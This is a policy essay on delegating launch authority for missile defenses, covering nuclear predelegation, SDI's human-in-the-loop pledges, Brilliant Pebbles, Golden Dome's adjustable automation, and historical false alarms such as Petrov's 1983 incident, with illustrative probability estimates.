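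A commander who has to ask the President for authority to fire faces all the delays of a presidential decision, unless the President has granted it in advance. Pentagon officials were saying that same month that the President might do so in a crisis. Congress had just asked for a human decision at an "appropriate level of authority," which would allow the commander either to seek authority at the time or to receive it in advance.

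### The precedent of nuclear air defense

The United States had already delegated a more dangerous decision. In the 1950s it prepared to shoot down Soviet bombers with small nuclear warheads, whose wide blast would make up for poor aim. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), an expert panel led by MIT president James Killian recommended in February 1955 that the military receive "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads." The panel wanted to hit the bombers as far as possible from their targets, and it thought the period after detection would be too short and hectic to get permission. President Eisenhower signed the authorization on April 18, 1956.

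The government meant to keep this authority secret, but in September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who commanded the air defenses, told *U.S. News & World Report* that the President had approved the use of any weapon "without reference to anybody" if a hostile aircraft was in the system. He said he would not have to wire Washington, though he would probably be on the phone with people when the weapon went off. Few people paid attention until *The New York Times* reported on the interview a year later, and the Pentagon then tightened its rules on discussing the subject.

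*Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, written for the White House, records that the first authorization covered air attacks on American territory and on the coastal zones where approaching aircraft had to identify themselves, along with a third category that is still secret. Thirteen months later Eisenhower approved a much wider authorization, which added attacks from the sea and attacks on American forces abroad, and appears to have allowed retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States. The authority could go no lower than commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces. The wider authorization was to take effect only after the President approved detailed instructions, and officials were still arguing over the draft instructions in August 1958.

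Lay, a senior official of the National Security Council, found several unresolved problems in that draft. It defined an attack as a major assault that immediately threatened the country or its major forces, yet one of its examples was a single submarine trying to slip into an American port. The draft let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker belonged to the Soviet bloc, and Lay asked whether it might come from a Middle Eastern country. It also let them strike attacking forces inside Soviet territory, which could amount to retaliation in the name of defense if long-range weapons were involved.

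A draft of the 1957 text, published in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, barred commanders from using nuclear weapons against minor attacks and required them to keep their response proportionate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instructions, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, allowed an officer to act only when the urgency "clearly does not permit" a decision by the President or someone empowered to act for him. The Joint Chiefs justified the delegation as an emergency measure because an attack might cut communications.

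A rule that lets a commander act only when there is no time for a presidential decision restrains him when he faces bombers, because they take hours to arrive and he can usually try to telephone the president first. In a boost-phase defense, there is almost never time for a presidential decision, so the same rule would give the commander the authority almost every time, even if every telephone worked.

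Eisenhower trusted his generals with nuclear warheads, so supporters of delegation can fairly argue that letting a general fire a small rocket with no warhead should be an easier case. But the later history is less reassuring. The National Security Archive (2001) published the instructions that grew out of the air-defense order, which the political scientist Peter Roman has called "Ike's Hair Trigger." The Archive also reports that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, six years after the first authorization, senior defense officials wanted to meet any bomber attack with conventional weapons only and did not realize how far the plans and deployments depended on nuclear ones.

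### Who may fire the ground-based interceptors

The question came back around 2000, when the Clinton administration was considering National Missile Defense, a plan for ground-based interceptors in the United States. Critics noted that a colonel or brigadier general in a control bunker would almost certainly make the decision to fire, and objected that he could "take the country to war" before the President knew of an attack. In *Strategic Weapons*, a one-paragraph commentary, Cole (2000) called this fear detached from reality. He replied that the interceptors could not attack another country, that an innocent satellite would already be too high for them to hit, and that if a nuclear missile really was on its way, it hardly mattered whether the country was technically at war. His first and third points are stronger than his second, which was too confident about satellites. In 2008 the US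 Navy destroyed a US satellite with a smaller interceptor fired from a ship.

Bunn took up the question in 2004, as the Bush administration prepared to deploy the first eight interceptors in Alaska and California. An ICBM flies for 20 to 30 minutes, but the interceptors, which would hit warheads in midcourse, need part of that time to reach them. She concluded that the President would probably have to delegate the authority to the military commander responsible for the mission, and perhaps to officers below him. In March of that year, Weller (2004) had compared the ordinary chain of command with shorter ones in *Command Structure of the Ballistic Missile Defense System*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis. He thought a "flattened" chain was a good starting point for the new system.

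Delegation worked only for the cases its drafters had anticipated. North Korea's launch of seven ballistic missiles over the July 4 weekend of 2009 prompted a discussion between the secretary of defense and his commanders. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* explains that the policy was clear about who could release interceptors against a missile headed for the United States, but not about other cases. A boost-phase defense would constantly face this gap, because nobody can be sure where a warhead will come down while its booster is still burning.

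US Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the American homeland, now holds the authority over the ground-based interceptors. A NORAD officer told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that NORAD detects the launch and gives the warning, and Northern Command conducts the engagement. The officer said NORAD's people stay in the room after the warning but have no say in whether to engage the missile. The Pentagon has also moved the soldiers who operate the interceptors, the 100th Missile Defense Brigade and the 49th Missile Defense Battalion, from Strategic Command to Northern Command to bring the units and the authority over them under one commander.

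Today, the officer Bunn had in mind is the head of Northern Command, a four-star general or admiral who answers to the secretary of defense and the President. The Pentagon does not publish the rules of engagement that determine whether the colonel on duty may fire without calling the commander.

### The laser that was a nuclear weapon

The arguments for delegating authority to fire a missile defense depend on its weapons being non-nuclear. They do not cover the X-ray laser, because an order to fire it was also an order to detonate a nuclear weapon. Bunn based her case for delegation on this difference, noting that only the President can decide to use nuclear weapons but that the interceptors of 2004 destroyed their targets by ramming them.

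The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit, and the scheme Carter examined kept the lasers on submarines instead. This made it harder to decide who should hold the authority. There would have been no time to ask the President before launching, so the submarine's captain would have needed the authority in advance. Eisenhower had delegated authority only as far down as fleet commanders, who ranked far above a submarine captain.

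A planner could have split the order in two, letting the captain launch the laser on his own authority and giving the President the rocket's climb time, a little under three minutes, to approve the explosion. The President would have kept control of nuclear release if his answer could reach the rocket in flight. But the Soviet Union would have seen the launch before the President decided, and could easily have mistaken a rocket rising from an American submarine near its coast for the start of a nuclear attack.

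### Whether a defensive shot is a decision about war

People who would delegate the boost-phase decision argue mainly that a mistake would be harmless. Cooper and St. Cyr made this argument about SDI, and Bunn thought that officers who fired the new interceptors in error would mostly regret wasting them. The argument is a good one for the interceptors in Alaska, because they strike far out in space, at an object that officers have tracked for minutes and expect to land in the United States.

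A boost-phase interceptor destroys a rocket above or near the country that launched it, before its destination is certain. If the rocket turns out to be a test missile or a satellite launcher, the United States has used force close to another country's territory without an elected official deciding to do so. Even if Washington calls it a defensive mistake, the other government may see it differently. American planners were aware of this problem even for midcourse interceptors. In 2004, Bunn listed as an unsolved question how to notify Russia of an interceptor launch so that Moscow would be less likely to misread it.

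Killian's panel also made this claim of harmlessness for nuclear warheads. According to the National Security Archive, the panel expected them to burst too high to pose much danger to people on the ground, and it called the added radioactivity "of no consequence at all." Because the same argument could be made for thousands of nuclear weapons, it is weak evidence that a president can safely stay out of the decision.

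Not firing also affects the President's later choices. A missile that gets through may kill a great many Americans, and Bunn expected the United States would then respond with overwhelming force. If the defense stops the missile, the President has more freedom to choose a response that spares the attacker's population. An officer who fires in time, without waiting for the President's order, may therefore leave the President with more control over the war.

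Which argument carries more weight depends largely on the size of the attack. Cooper had a massive launch in mind. When hundreds of missiles rise together, there is very little doubt about what they are, the war has already begun, and a call to the President would protect almost nothing. A defense against North Korea would more likely face one missile or a few, and a single missile may well be a test. In such a case, Cooper would have had his watch officer hold fire and leave the missile to the later layers. A boost-phase defense built to stop a single missile cannot wait without giving up its purpose, so whoever holds the authority would have to use it when the evidence is weakest.

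## What the human would decide, and what the machine would do

SDI officials promised that a person would hold the authority to use the defense, but they said much less about what that person would decide. An officer might switch on the whole defense and leave the battle to the computers, approve a plan the computers proposed, or approve every shot.

### Abrahamson's pledge

General Abrahamson, SDIO's director, promised Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas in a letter that "man will make the final engagement decision." According to The Christian Science Monitor, he was telling Bumpers that the Pentagon's plans did not conflict with the requirement for a human decision, which Congress had just passed.

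In military usage, an engagement can be a whole battle or an attack on a single target. Abrahamson almost certainly meant the whole battle. He gave a single time for the decision, 40 to 100 seconds after launch, and nobody could have approved hundreds of shots one by one in that minute. His pledge therefore covered one order to start firing, after which the computers would run the rest of the battle without needing another human decision.

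A defense with one switch and an officer beside it would satisfy the pledge. Abrahamson could make the pledge without changing any design, since SDI's timeline already gave the commander 28 seconds. Deciding what else people would do was harder. Colonel Richard Paul, whose Air Force division was working on that question, called it "a tough problem."

### The wording of SDIO's reports

In a March 1986 report to Congress, the Department of Defense (1986) said it would use the vocabulary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because engineers and diplomats often meant different things by the same word. In the treaty, a "component" was a whole radar, launcher or interceptor, while an engineer might use the word for a switch. But the treaty had no terms for human control, and SDIO's descriptions of human control varied.

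In January 1988, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) promised "positive man-in-the-loop" control. "Positive" presumably meant that the system would wait for an explicit order, and not just for the absence of a veto. SDIO also planned to put computers called "battle managers" on every satellite that carried interceptors. Once a person had started the battle, these computers would select the targets, depending on the nature of the attack and "the operational mode selected."

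Three months later, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) gave two versions of the order to fire. In one, "based on attack confirmation, the system is enabled," and the computers send target assignments to the weapons. SDIO did not say there who confirms the attack or enables the system. In the other, the information is "processed with man-in-the-loop" after the confirmation and before the weapons get their targets. That could mean an officer approves the targets, or only turns the system on. The battle-management system would then carry out the response, assess how well it had worked and revise it if necessary, so the computers might replace a plan a minute after a commander had approved it.

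By May 1990 the phrase had changed to "human-in-control" functions, the term used in the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative*. The change from "man" to "human" was probably just stylistic, but the change from "loop" to "control" could matter more. A system with a man in the loop has to stop and wait for him at least once, while a person can be in control of a system that never waits, as long as he can intervene.

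The 1990 report lists more decisions for people than Abrahamson's letter did: whether an event is an attack, how serious the attack is, which course of action to take, how to control the sensors and weapons, and what strategy to follow in allocating them. SDIO may therefore not have intended a weaker promise. But it was still studying these decisions and had not committed to leaving all of them to people.

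### Activation, plans and single shots

Suppose that one officer has the 28 seconds in SDI's time line, that each missile needs one shot, and that a plan covers up to 70 missiles at a time. The time he has for each decision depends on what he must approve and on the size of the attack:

| What the officer approves | 4 missiles | 1,400 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the whole defense | 28 s | 28 s |
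| A plan for each group of missiles | 28 s | 1.4 s per group |
| Each shot | 7 s per shot | 0.02 s per shot |

Activation takes the same time whatever the size of the attack, so it was the only kind of human control that SDIO could promise unconditionally. An officer could conceivably approve each shot against four missiles, but not against 1,400, because he or she would have to approve about nine shots a second even with the 150 seconds that slow-burning missiles would allow.

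A larger staff would not solve the problem. A hundred officers would each have 14 missiles and two seconds per missile. Their choices would also interfere with one another, because an interceptor that one officer has sent is no longer available to the others, and a satellite with ten interceptors may be in range of several missile fields. Only a computer could coordinate the officers within the same two seconds, and it would then be allocating the weapons.

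The officer could approve or reject a plan that the computers propose, such as attacking the heavy missiles first and leaving the rest to the ground-based interceptors, but the details would quickly go out of date. A satellite in low orbit moves about 210 kilometers in 28 seconds, so some interceptors that could reach a booster when he starts reading can no longer reach it when he finishes. If the computers keep updating the plan while he reads, he approves something other than what he read. He could approve the general idea and let the computers work out the details, but that is close to simply activating the system.

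People can choose the general approach before an attack, and SDIO expected them to make such choices, such as the defense's "operational mode." Under the January 1988 plan, the commander of the defense would help select the American retaliation so that the defense's mode could support it. SDIO also left military and political authorities to decide whether the midcourse interceptors should mainly limit damage to the country or protect the forces that would strike back. A president could spend weeks on these important decisions, but he would have to base them on an imagined attack, and the actual one might not fit any of the modes.

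### The battle-management study

The Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association, a professional society for military communications specialists, concluded in a battle-management report for SDIO that a team of officers could not possibly run the many parts of a strategic defense. There would be too much information and uncertainty, and events would move too fast.

The association expected the first system to be semi-automatic, with people making some of the decisions about which weapons to use. In later systems, computers would make those decisions too, since those systems were to add new kinds of weapons and sensors, and the Soviet Union would probably have faster-burning missiles by then. Even in the first system, people would probably make most of their decisions in the midcourse phase, when officers would have minutes to choose. The boost phase would be too short for people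 to make these decisions.

The association's forecast is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of Abrahamson's pledge. If computers eventually chose every weapon and every target, the "final engagement decision" could only be the decision to switch the defense on.

Human judgment still played a part in the choices handed to the computers, because people had to write the software. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the big challenge for researchers was to reproduce in software how officers would think through such decisions. SDIO acknowledged in its April 1988 report that tested and proven algorithms did not exist, because no earlier system had handled the same data or operated under the same conditions. It was developing software to assign weapons to targets and to judge whether a shot had worked. It also planned to test an algorithm for "situation assessment and strategic planning"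 in 1988. With such an algorithm, the computers would interpret the attack for the officer and suggest a response, as well as carry out his decision.

### Screens, prototypes and trials

An officer's choice depends heavily on what his screen shows, and in January 1988, when the newspaper published Abrahamson's pledge, the screens were still vague concepts. That month Dale Seastrom, the Ford Aerospace manager, listed the questions his company's prototype center was supposed to answer, including what information the decision-maker needs, how to display it, and whether people have any role in selecting weapons.

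By April 1988 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization had begun to prototype displays, and it reported that its first experiments had "identified real-time display loading effects." The phrase presumably refers to what happens when a display has to show more objects than the equipment, or the person watching it, can keep up with. The finding is useful to engineers but is little help in judging whether an officer would recognize an attack.

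SDIO planned an experimental command center as the next step. Cuts to its 1988 budget delayed that work, and SDIO warned that it would take longer to validate the operational concept, including the division of labor between people and computers. US Space Command, which was to represent the future operators, was still writing a concept of operations, due late that year.

In 1990 SDIO made human control the main subject of its command-center research. It planned to build the Pilot Command Center, an engineering model, in stages between 1990 and 1994, though SDI ended in 1993. The first version was for experiments on the human decisions listed in the 1990 report, from confirming an attack to allocating weapons. The 1991 version would deal with managing the sensors, and the 1992 version with controlling the whole system.

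These trials followed the pledge by about two years. In May 1990 SDIO described them as work in progress and gave no error rates or reaction times. The most informative trial would have presented officers with a mixture of attacks, harmless launches and faulty data, and counted how often they wrongly fired or wrongly held back. Comparing their results with those of the software alone would have shown whether human control made the defense safer or only slowed it down.

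### Brilliant Pebbles

By then SDIO had also replaced the earlier plan's few hundred satellites with Brilliant Pebbles, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory concept for several thousand interceptors that would each orbit alone. It kept the older design as a backup. The Defense Department estimated that the change would cut the cost of a first system from $69 billion to about $55 billion. The Soviet Union would also find it harder to destroy thousands of small targets than a few hundred large ones.

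Each interceptor would wait in orbit inside a "life jacket," a housing that supplied power, cooling, communications and protection. The interceptor would carry its own sensors and computer for guidance and battle management. When it began an attack, it would shed the life jacket, accelerate with a rocket stage that later dropped away, and hit the missile at several kilometers per second. SDIO called the interceptor autonomous. In a letter to Congress, the secretary of defense listed autonomy as one of the interceptors' military advantages because it would make them more readily available.

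SDIO placed all of the human-in-control functions in its ground facilities. The command center was to "provide human decisionmaking," and a separate control center would monitor the interceptors' condition and control their basic functions. A person would therefore have to enable the constellation with a command from the ground. After that, each interceptor could find a booster, steer toward it and strike it without further instructions.

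With this design, activation is nearly the only human control left. Under the earlier plan, satellites passed target information to one another, so an officer could conceivably have stopped the process partway. An interceptor with its own battle management makes many of the targeting choices on board. Yet the 1990 report still listed weapon control and allocation strategies among the human decisions under study. Humans can make those decisions with this design only if they set the strategy beforehand, for instance by programming the interceptors to attack heavy missiles first, and the command to enable the interceptors puts that strategy into effect.

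How much the human decides then depends on how much the command allows. If it enables the interceptors until somebody withdraws it, an officer who sends it during a crisis has in effect issued a standing order, and two days later the interceptors may attack a launch he knows nothing about. A command that expires after ten minutes is much closer to a decision about one attack. A designer could also limit the command to certain missile fields, so that the interceptors would not attack a satellite launch from somewhere else. Limits like these might increase human control more than another ten seconds of thinking time would, and they would not require extra interceptors.

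In independent reviews in 1989, the Defense Science Board and JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, examined whether Brilliant Pebbles could work rather than who would decide to fire it. They found no fundamental flaw and recommended technical improvements.

### Whether half a minute is enough to decide anything

Critics had long argued that such a defense would have to respond so fast that computers would control it, with no human judgment to overrule them. Promising that a human will decide answers this objection only if that person might actually refuse.

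The officer would have good reason to say yes. His screen shows how many missiles have launched, what type they are and where they came from, but this information comes from the same satellites and software that produced the recommendation to respond. He cannot check a single track in 28 seconds, and the computers are still calculating the tracks for part of that time. If he approves whatever the computers recommend, removing him would only make the defense fire a few seconds earlier.

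The officer does decide something if he has information that the computers lack. He may know that the Soviet Union has announced a missile test for that morning, or that one of the satellites has been sending bad data since midnight. He may notice that the screen shows a thousand missiles coming from a place that has no silos. Half a minute is enough to recognize these cases, because they require no calculation, so he is a reasonable safeguard against obvious errors. He is a poor one against a false attack that looks real in every respect, which he could not detect in that time.

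He also knows whether there is a crisis, which is why Pentagon officials answered the critics by pointing to the days or weeks of tension before an attack. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the system falsely reports an attack once in ten years, or about once in 520 weeks. Suppose also the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000 in an ordinary week and 1 in 50 in a week of severe crisis.

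In the ordinary week, the chance that a reported attack is real is

0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.00192) = 0.5%

In the crisis week, it is

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.00192) = 91%

The officer sees the same screen in both weeks, but he should almost certainly hold fire in the first and almost certainly shoot in the second. The Pentagon officials were right that the days before an attack can prepare the decision, and with these numbers those days matter far more than anything he could work out in 28 seconds.

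However, that also helps the critics. If an officer concludes on Tuesday that any alarm this week will be real, he has already made his decision and only carries it out when the alarm comes on Thursday. A computer set to a higher alert on Tuesday would do much the same. In a calm week, an officer who reasons correctly will distrust the alarm, so the defense will probably stay off during a real surprise attack. If such an attack is as unlikely as the officials thought, that risk is acceptable for the sake of avoiding false activations. But the boost-phase layer would then protect the country mainly against attacks it already expected.

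The calculation also assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis than in a calm week. If the Soviet Union tested missiles or moved its forces to show resolve, false alarms might be ten times as common, and the 91% would fall to about 51%. The officer would then need all the available outside information but would have no more time to gather it.

### Golden Dome's adjustable automation

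General Guetlein, who manages Golden Dome, has proposed letting operators adjust how much of the work is automated. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) reported his August 11 speech in Huntsville, Alabama. He wants artificial intelligence to combine the data from every sensor, choose the best weapon for each threat, direct the shot and assess the damage. Operators could set the automation anywhere "from none to fully automated," and would move toward full automation as the fight became too fast for people. The "100% human-in-the-loop" peacetime mode that he described in September would be the lowest setting.

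Not everyone thinks the lower settings are realistic. *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025) reported the argument of Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, that a defense against massed missile attacks needs command and control that makes decisions without human input. The Army, meanwhile, was still working out what its own people do. According to *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (Defense News, 2025), it planned to start by defining the functions that operators perform at their terminals, and to use what it learned from the new missile defense of Guam.

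The public has had few chances to follow the discussion. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred Defense Department officials from discussing Golden Dome at the annual missile defense symposium. Reporters could not attend the industry meeting there, although it was unclassified. Defense One (2025) obtained the slides, which included a concept for using artificial intelligence in fire control.

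Guetlein's proposal makes good sense for short-range defenses, because an operator has time to think about one drone but not about two hundred. It works less well for a boost-phase defense, because a missile burns for the same time in peacetime as in war. An officer who must approve the first shot against a solid-fuel missile has 30 seconds in either case. Unless the Pentagon buys the extra interceptors needed to make up for the human delay, the defense will be weakest in peacetime.

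The number of shots increases with the size of the attack. An officer could approve the shot against a single missile himself, but against a hundred missiles he could only activate the defense. Because an attack can grow from one missile to a hundred within a minute, somebody would have to switch the system from individual approval to automatic fire while the boosters were burning. An officer who made that switch would in effect be deciding to activate the defense, with just as little time. If the software made the switch when it counted enough missiles, the peacetime promise of a human in the loop would hold only until the count reached the limit.

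In October Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, objected that Guetlein had described a slider without saying who moves it. They asked who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system would then carry out by itself, and which it would reject. They also asked what would happen once an adversary learned what moves the slider. The adversary could keep tensions low and strike while the system was on its slow setting, or raise tensions until the system was automatic and then launch something harmless.

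Their objection is slightly too strong, since Guetlein had said in August that "the warfighter" would select the level. But that word could mean anyone from the four-star head of Northern Command to the crew on duty, and it leaves open whether they would need the President's permission. The contracts don't settle the matter either. Gopalaswamy and Dant reviewed the program's awards and found contracts for sensors, interceptors and launches, but none for a rule on when sensor data should lead to a shot, or for a test of such a rule. Twelve companies are building prototype interceptors for a four-stage competition, and all the competitors passed the first stage in August 2026. Guetlein described the first three stages as tests of the design, the hardware and its performance in space. An interceptor doesn't have to work with the rest of Golden Dome, including whatever gives it the order to fire,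 until the fourth stage.

Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend writing the rules in advance, citing Israel's Home Front Command as a model. When an Israeli radar detects a rocket, the system can warn the public within seconds without anyone's approval, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and have practiced them on thousands of real launches. The comparison is helpful but limited, because a false siren sends people to a shelter, while a false order to an interceptor could destroy another country's rocket. The United States also lacks comparable experience to learn from, since it has never faced an ICBM attack.

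As a partial substitute, SDIO had suggested in January 1988 exercising the system on real missile tests and satellite launches as they happened. Golden Dome's crews could do the same and get plenty of practice at detecting and tracking rockets, but the right decision in every exercise would be to hold fire.

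## How a false activation could happen and what it would cause

American warning crews have had to hold fire many times outside exercises, because the sensors and computers that would activate a boost-phase defense often register events that are not attacks. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) published the official count in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers at NORAD and the other main command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless readings or about sensors that somebody had moved or adjusted. They held another 147, about one every four days, to discuss detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms reached a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None reached the top level, a missile attack conference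 with the President.

The officers in these conferences could take several minutes to sort out the readings, but a boost-phase defense would have to do it within about a minute of launch.

### What can set off a false activation

Warning satellites look for heat, and Hart and Goldwater explained that other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can resemble a missile's exhaust. They also explained that operators cannot simply make the satellites less sensitive, because the satellites might then miss a launch. Radars have produced false alarms too. In 1960 a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In October 1979 another radar misidentified an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit as a missile from a submarine.

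A real but harmless missile launch could also trigger a false activation. On March 15, 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands during training, and one seemed to be heading toward the United States. The Office of Technology Assessment's fourth-launch rule might have activated a defense if the launches had come close enough together, but Hart and Goldwater did not report how far apart they were.

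Computer errors can also cause false warnings of an attack. NORAD officials told the senators that a computer or a piece of communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. None of the alarms described here was deliberate, but an adversary could try to cause one by breaking into the computers, or could fire cheap rockets without warheads to use up the interceptors before a real attack.

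GAO, Congress's auditing agency, judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that NORAD could have prevented its computer failures. But it said launches could be misread again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions."

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The National Security Archive found that software for testing the computers with a simulated attack had somehow sent its data to the live displays. Newspapers had reported instead that somebody loaded the wrong tape. NORAD could not reproduce the failure afterward.

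*NORAD False Alarm*, a set of White House memos (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), reports that officers at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong. The warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference rejected the alarm in less than six minutes. By then ten fighters were taking off, and the President's emergency command aircraft also took off without him.

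The failures of 1980 came from a single electronic component that cost 46 cents. To check that its lines to the other command posts worked, NORAD continually sent them a message giving the number of attacking missiles, normally a row of zeros. The faulty component turned some of the zeros into 2s. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives the timings. On May 28, the Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. On June 3, it showed 2 missiles and soon 200, and within two minutes the command had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The conference on that alarm ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

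Technicians then installed a program to catch the error if it came back. The error came back on June 6, the program failed to stop it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

In each case the officers suspected a mistake from the beginning because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers jumped around without any pattern, and different command posts displayed different attacks. A person can spot obvious errors like these in half a minute.

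The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 might not have caused a boost-phase defense to shoot, even if they had activated it. The attacks existed only in the computers that processed the satellites' data, and an interceptor needs the track of an actual booster to aim at. But an activated defense remains dangerous until somebody switches it off. If the June 3 alarm had turned one on for 32 minutes, any rocket that rose in that time could have become a target. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, warned of a similar coincidence when he said the alarms could have ended worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

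### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that an American missile had left its silo in Montana. The number of reported missiles then rose to five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the warning center south of Moscow that night, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

The satellite had probably detected reflected sunlight. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) found that the satellite, the missile field and the sun were aligned at that moment, so sunlight could have reflected off high-altitude clouds over Montana toward the satellite. The Soviet designers had chosen a low viewing angle to keep out the natural background, but near the equinox that angle made the reflections far stronger. RFE/RL reported that a computer program should have filtered them out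 but failed.

Petrov judged the alarm false in less than five minutes, largely on a guess, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He recalled that he and his crew spent the first 15 seconds in shock, which is more than half of the 28 seconds in SDI's time line.

| Alarm | Cause | Time people needed |
|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | Test data on live displays | First doubts within 60 s, rejected in under 6 min |
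| May 28, 1980 | Faulty component | None, since the display cleared after 6 s |
| June 3, 1980 | Faulty component | Early doubts, conference closed after 32 min |
| June 6, 1980 | Faulty component | Conference called after 2 min, alert ended after 17 min |
| September 26, 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | Rejected in under 5 min |

Even a slow-burning SS-18 would leave a commander only about 150 seconds to decide. The American officers of 1979 had their first doubts within that time but did not reject the alarm until after it would have run out. Petrov took five minutes, as long as the SS-18's whole boost phase. The comparison is a little unfair, because they did not have a boost-phase commander's reason to hurry. Petrov told the BBC in 2013, as quoted by the AI Incident Database, that no rule set how long he could think before reporting. A deadline of 28 seconds would have made him answer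 sooner, but probably with worse judgment.

Petrov's reasoning would also be less useful today. He doubted the alarm mainly because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. That was sensible when the enemy had more than a thousand, but North Korea might choose to fire only five.

### The chance of at least one false activation

Suppose that an automatic trigger has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false activation each day, and that the defense stays on for ten years, or 3,650 days. The chance of at least one false activation is

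1 − (1 − 0.0001)^3,650 = 31%

If the defense is armed only during crises, for ten days a year, the exponent falls to 100 and the chance to about 1%.

A trigger that reliable would be hard to build. At the rate of 1979 and 1980, it would face about 980 possible threats in ten years and could mistake no more than one in about 2,700 for an attack. Many of the 147 detections were probably too small to meet any sensible condition for firing, so the task is easier than the ratio suggests. But officers at the time sent four alarms to the next level, about one for every 37 detections.

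Arming the defense only in crises would reduce the risk of a false activation by less than the drop in armed days suggests, because the risk is higher during a crisis. Crises bring more alerts, exercises and troop movements, and so more signals that somebody could misread. In 1961, at the height of the Berlin crisis, a false signal of an attack sent bombers loaded with hydrogen bombs to their runways for four minutes, according to Fryklund's *4-Minute Nightmare* (1962) in the *Washington Star*. People under strain may also misread ordinary events. On September 1, 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet air defenses mistook a Korean airliner for an American reconnaissance plane and shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. Chatham House, a British research institute, attributes the mistake partly to radar tracks that crossed and partly to the fear and distrust of that year.

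Suppose a false activation is ten times as likely on a crisis day as on a calm day, or 1 in 1,000. The chance of a false activation over ten years is then about 9.5% for a defense armed only in crises and 37% for one that is always armed. Disarming the defense in calm times still prevents about three-quarters of false activations.

Arming the defense only in crises prevents a much smaller share of the expected harm than of the false activations, because it mostly prevents the less damaging ones. If the expected number of false activations over ten years is 0.355 on calm days and 0.1 on crisis days, and one in a crisis does 50 times as much damage as one in peacetime, then the expected damage, counting a peacetime activation as 1, is 0.355 from calm days and 0.1 × 50 = 5 from crisis days. Switching the defense off on calm days removes only about 7% of the total. All of these numbers are invented,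 but the result does not depend much on their exact values.

The risk of a false activation is also not independent from day to day, because a defense that has misfired once is more likely to misfire again until someone finds the cause. In 1980, the same faulty component failed three times in ten days. Finding the cause can take much longer than rejecting the alarm. NORAD's commander, Hartinger, forwarded an investigation report on the November 1979 failure that was dated February 1980.

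### What it would cause in peacetime

If there is no rocket, the interceptors fly to an empty point in space and burn up or drift away. At the American Physical Society's prices for 5,500 interceptors, each costs about $18 million to $33 million, so firing two at each of Petrov's five phantom missiles would cost $180 million to $330 million. The spent interceptors would leave a gap in the constellation until the United States replaced them, and a country that watched them launch would know where the gap was.

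Hitting a real rocket would be more serious. If an interceptor hits a missile early in the boost phase, the missile's warheads will probably land in the launching country, as the Los Angeles Times' *Through the Holes in 'Star Wars'* pointed out about Soviet missiles. A missile on a test flight normally carries dummy warheads, but burning fuel and heavy debris would still fall on somebody's territory. The worst case is a rocket with a crew. Russia and China launch astronauts from inland sites, on boosters that burn for minutes and are very bright in the infrared.

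The diplomatic damage is hard to estimate, but the false alarm of November 1979 gives a lower limit. The United States fired nothing that day, but Leonid Brezhnev still wrote secretly to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger." Washington replied that parts of his message were inaccurate and unacceptable, and Moscow answered that the reply was not satisfactory. Destroying a rocket would provoke a much angrier exchange. However, the shooting down of the Korean airliner did not lead to war, even though it killed hundreds of civilians in one of the worst years of the Cold War. If relations were calm, the United States would most likely face a severe crisis that apologies and compensation could settle.

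### What it would cause in a crisis

If an American missile defense activated during a crisis when the Soviet Union had launched nothing, Soviet leaders might fear that the United States was about to strike first. The Office of Technology Assessment described this fear in its 1985 study of missile defense. A partial defense may be unable to stop a full Soviet attack, but it might cope with a "ragged" retaliation by the missiles that survived an American first strike. A Soviet general who saw the defense activate could therefore conclude that he had to launch his own missiles before the American ones landed.

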